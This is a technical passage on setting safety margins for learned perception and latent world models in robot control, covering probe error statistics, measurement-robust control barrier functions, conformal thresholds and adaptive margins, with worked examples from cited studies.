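The robot's original probe has Gaussian errors with σ = 5 cm. With a margin, its chance of calling an unsafe state safe is

P(false-safe | m) = Φ(−(κ + |m|)/σ).

The next table applies this formula, and the matching one for safe states, to several margins.

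| Margin κ | Called safe just inside the limit | All unsafe states called safe | Safe states refused, 0–5 m test | Safe states refused, within 25 cm of the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 50% | 6.7% | 0.4% | 8% |
| 5 cm | 16% | 1.4% | 1.2% | 22% |
| 8.2 cm | 5% | 0.35% | 1.8% | 33% |
| 10 cm | 2.3% | 0.14% | 2.1% | 40% |
| 15 cm | 0.13% | 0.006% | 3.2% | 60% |

A margin equal to the RMSE, 5 cm, still lets 16% of the states just inside the limit be classified as safe. A margin of 8.2 cm lowers this to 5% and makes false-safe errors about 19 times rarer overall than with no margin.

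On the test set with distances from 0 to 5 m, the 8.2 cm margin rejects only 1.8% of safe states. If the robot works mostly within 25 cm of the boundary, the margin rejects 33% of them. Most test states are far from any obstacle, so the average understates both the probe's errors and the share of safe states rejected near the boundary. Average accuracy is also a poor guide to choosing κ. It falls from 99.2% to 98.3% with the 8.2 cm margin because the extra rejections outnumber the false-safe errors that the margin prevents.

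In open space, a wider margin lengthens the path only slightly. On the route around the pillar, 8.2 cm of extra clearance adds 7 cm to a 4.32 m path. In the middle of an 80 cm doorway, however, the robot is 40 cm from each side, and the extra margin raises the rate at which the probe rejects the position from 2% to 36%.

The margin can also depend on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a false-safe error is C times as bad as a false-unsafe one. The robot should accept a reading only if the probability that the state is unsafe is at most 1/(1 + C). With evenly spread distances, C = 19 gives a margin of 8.2 cm and C = 999 gives 15.5 cm. The margin grows slowly because large Gaussian errors are rare. A probe that makes large errors more often would need a much wider margin.

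The probe with R² = 0.95 needs a far wider margin. At the boundary its readings average 0.41 m, because of shrinkage, with a standard deviation of 0.31 m. To pass only 5% of the states just inside the limit, it needs

κ = 0.11 + 1.645 × 0.31 ≈ 0.63 m,

which triples the threshold from 0.30 to 0.93 m. This probe then refuses about 12% of the safe states in the 0–5 m test and 91% of positions in the middle of the doorway. A margin equal to its RMSE of 0.32 m would pass 25% of the states just inside the limit, compared with 16% for the unbiased probe, because part of the margin only cancels the bias.

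Correcting the shrinkage first would reduce the margin to about 0.54 m without changing any decisions. The correction stretches all the readings by the same rule, so the same states fall on each side of the new threshold. To refuse fewer safe states at the same false-safe rate, the engineer needs a probe with less scatter.

### Worst-case bounds inside the controller

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, build the margin into the controller. For an ordinary barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe set, the controller in continuous time must choose an action u that satisfies

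dh/dt ≥ −α·h,

where α is a positive rate.

A controller that relies on a camera has only an estimate x̂ of the state. If the estimate is never off by more than ε, it is enough to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α·h + ε·(L₁ + L₂ + L₃·‖u‖),

with both h and dh/dt calculated from x̂. The constants limit how fast three quantities can change with the state: the part of dh/dt that doesn't depend on the action (L₁), the term α·h (L₂), and the effect of the action on h (L₃).

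For a robot that sets its own speed directly, this is the inflation rule. Here dq/dt = u and h = q − τ, so L₁ and L₃ are zero and L₂ equals α. The condition becomes

u ≥ −α·(q̂ − τ − ε),

which is the ordinary condition with the threshold raised by κ = ε. Most machines need more than this, because an error in the estimated state also makes the controller misjudge the effects of its own actions. The term L₃·‖u‖ therefore demands a larger margin for stronger actions.

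If ε is too large, there may be no action that satisfies the condition. Dean and colleagues derive how much error the method can tolerate at each state and use the result to plan data collection. In their simplified error model, part of the error shrinks with the square root of the number of nearby training examples, so halving it takes four times as many. The engineer should collect the most data where the tolerable error is smallest. Dean and colleagues also note that the guarantee needs an error bound at every state, while machine learning analyses usually consider mean error.

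The test used a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. A model trained on 800 images estimated its position and pitch. The Segway left its safe set with an ordinary barrier function but stayed inside with a margin for errors up to 0.2. The largest error in the successful run was 0.201, which slightly exceeded the assumed bound without visible harm.

Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, applied the method to a real Segway. The vehicle drove at 1 m/s toward a line 2 m from its starting area, estimating its position with a camera. The team compared the camera's estimates with a motion-capture system and set the error bound at 0.4 m. Without the margin, the estimated position stayed on the safe side while the real Segway crossed the line after 6.7 seconds. With the margin, both stayed on the safe side. However, the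 margin leaves up to 0.4 m of space unused when the camera is accurate, and larger errors remain possible because the bound came from measurements.

*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) argues that a measurement-robust barrier function may not exist even when an ordinary one does, and that the engineer has to know the error bound in advance to build one. The paper instead adds a safety term that depends on how strongly the controls affect h and can be built without an error bound. With this term, the system stays inside the original safe set when errors are small and can stray a limited distance outside it when they are larger. Calculating that distance still requires an error bound.

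Their simulations also show that too much caution can keep a robot from doing its task. The robot had to follow a winding path that left a corridor in places, while a safety filter kept it inside. With a strong safety term and small errors, the robot stayed near the middle of the corridor and did not follow the path at all. Very large safety terms can also reduce robustness, because they make the controller react sharply to small changes in the estimated state.

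### Margins set by the worst failure

If the engineer has no error bound, simulation can show which unsafe states receive the highest scores. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, work with neural networks that learn a value function for the true state rather than a latent one. Because the network makes mistakes, an earlier method by the same two researchers raises the threshold from zero to

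δ = the highest learned value of any state from which the system actually fails.

Every state with a value above δ is then safe under the learned controller. The margin δ is the smallest that the inflation rule allows when it is applied to a value function instead of a distance.

The true maximum is unknown, so the earlier method estimates it from random simulations and accepts only a region in which no sampled state fails. One badly misjudged state can therefore exclude a large region. In a nine-dimensional problem with three cars that must not collide, the region without failures had a volume of 0.56. Lin and Bansal instead allow some failures and calculate what the sample still guarantees. If k of N sampled states fail, the true share of unsafe states in the region is below ε with confidence 1 − β, provided that

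Σ (N choose i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, summed over i from 0 to k.

Lowering the guaranteed safe share from 99.999% to 99.974% increased the accepted region's volume from 0.56 to 0.81. The guarantee is an average over that region, so the remaining unsafe states could all lie close to its edge.

Sometimes no threshold helps. For a simulated rocket that had to land while avoiding no-go zones, no region met a target of 99.99%. The researchers then retrained the network on simulated outcomes, weighting overestimates of safety a thousand times more heavily than underestimates, and obtained a usable region with a volume of 0.19. For the three cars, where the original network was already good, the same retraining increased the volume by only 2.3%.

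### Conformal thresholds

Conformal calibration uses held-out cases to set the margin so that a chosen share of dangerous cases may pass. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) uses it to control how close a robot may come to a situation the user wants to avoid. The user supplies an image of that situation, and the filter compares the image's latent state with the robot's current one. Calibration uses pairs of situations that count as "too close" and sets the threshold so that the filter recognises a chosen share of such pairs.

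In a simulated driving task, Agrawal and colleagues defined "too close" as within 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 m. The car's closest approach averaged 0.377, 0.477 and 0.569 m respectively, so the calibrated threshold did control the distance. These averages exceed the chosen radii by only 7 or 8 cm, although the paper states that they exceed the radius plus a margin of 0.1. That margin is added to the similarity score, so it need not correspond to 10 cm on the ground. Despite these averages, the car entered the forbidden circle in 8–12% of runs from starting points where safety was possible.

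One reason may be that the conformal guarantee covers the similarity score, but the filter applies the threshold to a value function learned from that score. The team assumes that the value function's errors are small.

A second experiment measures the downside of calibration when the sensors lack information. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Tilting a full bottle causes a spill. One world model received colour images alone, which show the rice only after it leaves the bottle. The other also received data from a touch sensor on the robot's finger.

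Before each movement, the filter simulated the next 16 steps and took the highest predicted probability of a spill. Without calibration, the colour-only model greatly underestimated the risk. It predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill, while the model with touch did so for only one in 50 trials.

The team then used 50 recorded spills to set a threshold for each model, with the aim of letting through 12% of spills. The colour-only filter had to stop the robot whenever the predicted probability reached 2%. The filter with touch could wait until 24%. Each filter then faced 50 full and 50 empty bottles:

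| | Colour only | Colour and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for stopping | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Full bottles poured (spills) | 14% | 14% |
| Empty bottles poured (harmless) | 18% | 60% |

Both filters came close to the 12% target, but the colour-only filter allowed less than a third as many harmless pours. It allowed pours from 7 of the full bottles and 9 of the empty ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A filter that ignored the bottle and allowed one movement in six at random would have done about as well. Calibration made the colour-only filter allow fewer pours, but the images still did not show which bottles were full.

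### Margins that follow the observed error

A fixed margin has to cover the robot's worst conditions, so it is wider than necessary the rest of the time. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal let the margin change while the robot works. At each step, the filter measures the distance between the latent state the world model predicted and the one the encoder produces from the new image. It calculates a radius from recent distances, then searches within that radius of the next predicted latent state for the point with the lowest safety value. It uses that value to decide whether to intervene.

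When predictions are accurate, the radius is small and the filter rarely interferes. The radius grows if too many errors exceed it. The method also caps the radius, because a wide search would find latent vectors that correspond to no real situation.

In one simulation, a car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. An earlier filter treats states as unsafe when the predictions of several networks differ. The networks gave similar predictions that were all wrong, so the filter did not react in time and the car crashed. The new filter detected the prediction errors and steered the car away from the obstacle.

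The researchers also tested the new filter on a real robot arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the filters received outdated images, the new one prevented twice as many failures as the best competing method. In simulated tasks with altered conditions, it left more tasks unfinished, because the controller often could not resume after an intervention.

The method has a statistical guarantee, but it is loose. With the settings from the simulated arm task, it says with 95% probability that the prediction error exceeds the radius in at most

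30% + 17/T

of the T steps in a run, provided the run resembles the calibration data. Even in a very long run, that permits the error to exceed the radius almost a third of the time. Cao and Bansal describe the method as reactive and claim no formal guarantee of safety.

The method also cannot react to anything the encoder discards. In the two-coordinate system that Mootz and colleagues built, the measured error would stay at zero, and the margin would shrink as the danger grew.

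### A margin for what the encoder discards

Mootz and colleagues therefore divide the margin into two parts, one for errors in the latent model and one for the fiber defect, the drop in true safety among states that share a latent state. Let φ(z) be the safety score that the controller tries to keep above zero, L its steepest slope, and γ the largest error in the predicted rate of change of z. The controller enforces a barrier condition in the latent model, so in the real system

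dφ/dt ≥ −α·φ − L·γ.

If φ drops to −Lγ/α, the right-hand side is zero and φ can fall no further. The true signed distance can be lower than φ by at most the largest fiber defect, D. The total margin is therefore

κ = L·γ/α + D.

This assumes that φ does not overstate safety at the reference state of any fiber. The engineer must also check that the controller can enforce the stricter limit, because a system that can stop at the original boundary may be unable to stop at the stricter one.

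In the cart-and-pole experiment, the safety score is at most 1, so a margin of 1 leaves no usable track. For the plain encoders, the part of the margin for model error averaged 0.195 and the median defect was 0.803, which together use up almost the entire range. For the encoders trained to keep the cart's position, the figures were 0.345 and 0.032, so the cart could use roughly the central 60% of the track, or somewhat less after a correction for the probe's own error.

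The formula also shows why a strict setting of α left so few usable bounds. The figures above use α = 4. With α = 1, the model-error term is four times as large. For the encoders that keep the position, it is about 1.4, which is more than the whole track allows.

### When no margin is wide enough

No finite margin can compensate for an unbounded fiber defect. With the encoder that drops the cart's position and speed, the overestimate of safety grows as long as the cart rolls away from the centre, so it eventually exceeds any margin κ.

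A saturated classifier score causes a different problem, because raising the cutoff may add hardly any distance. With 5 cm of noise in the distance, even the best classifier would need a cutoff of about 0.999999999 to require 30 cm of clearance beyond the threshold, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds that cutoff to 1. Using the raw score before it is converted to a probability avoids the rounding, but training doesn't give that score a fixed relation to metres.

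In unfamiliar states, the errors can be much larger than any in the data used to set the margin. The warning threshold for the surgical-arm network of Ghiasi and colleagues would have to rise from 200 mm to more than 704 mm to catch all five close configurations that the network misread, and the predicted distance could be even higher in the next unfamiliar configuration. An alternative is to treat unfamiliar states as unsafe, but a detector can miss them, as happened in the slippery zone. A detector can also be too sensitive. In the simulated arm task of *When World Models Lie*, the filter based on disagreement had the fewest failures under altered conditions, but it often brought the robot to a standstill.

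A margin based on average error is too narrow if errors are larger near the boundary. The probe with errors of 15 cm within 5 cm of the boundary and 5 cm elsewhere has an RMSE of only 5.4 cm over the whole test set. An engineer aiming for a 5% false-safe rate at the boundary would multiply that RMSE by 1.645 and choose a margin of 8.9 cm, but the actual rate there would be 28%. A 5% rate requires a margin of 25 cm, and the engineer could only discover this by measuring errors near the boundary separately.

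A margin also protects less when the planner selects plans whose safety the probe overestimates. Suppose again that each plan would bring the robot to 0.25 m from an obstacle. With the original probe and a margin of 8.2 cm, each plan has a 0.4% chance of passing. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 4% for ten plans and 98% for 1,000. Keeping that chance at 5% for 1,000 plans requires a margin of 14.4 cm, assuming the errors are Gaussian and unrelated to the search. A planner that adjusts its plans step by step to raise the predicted safety can move toward the probe's largest overestimates. The margin κ must then be wide enough to reject even the unsafe state with the highest reading that the planner can reach.
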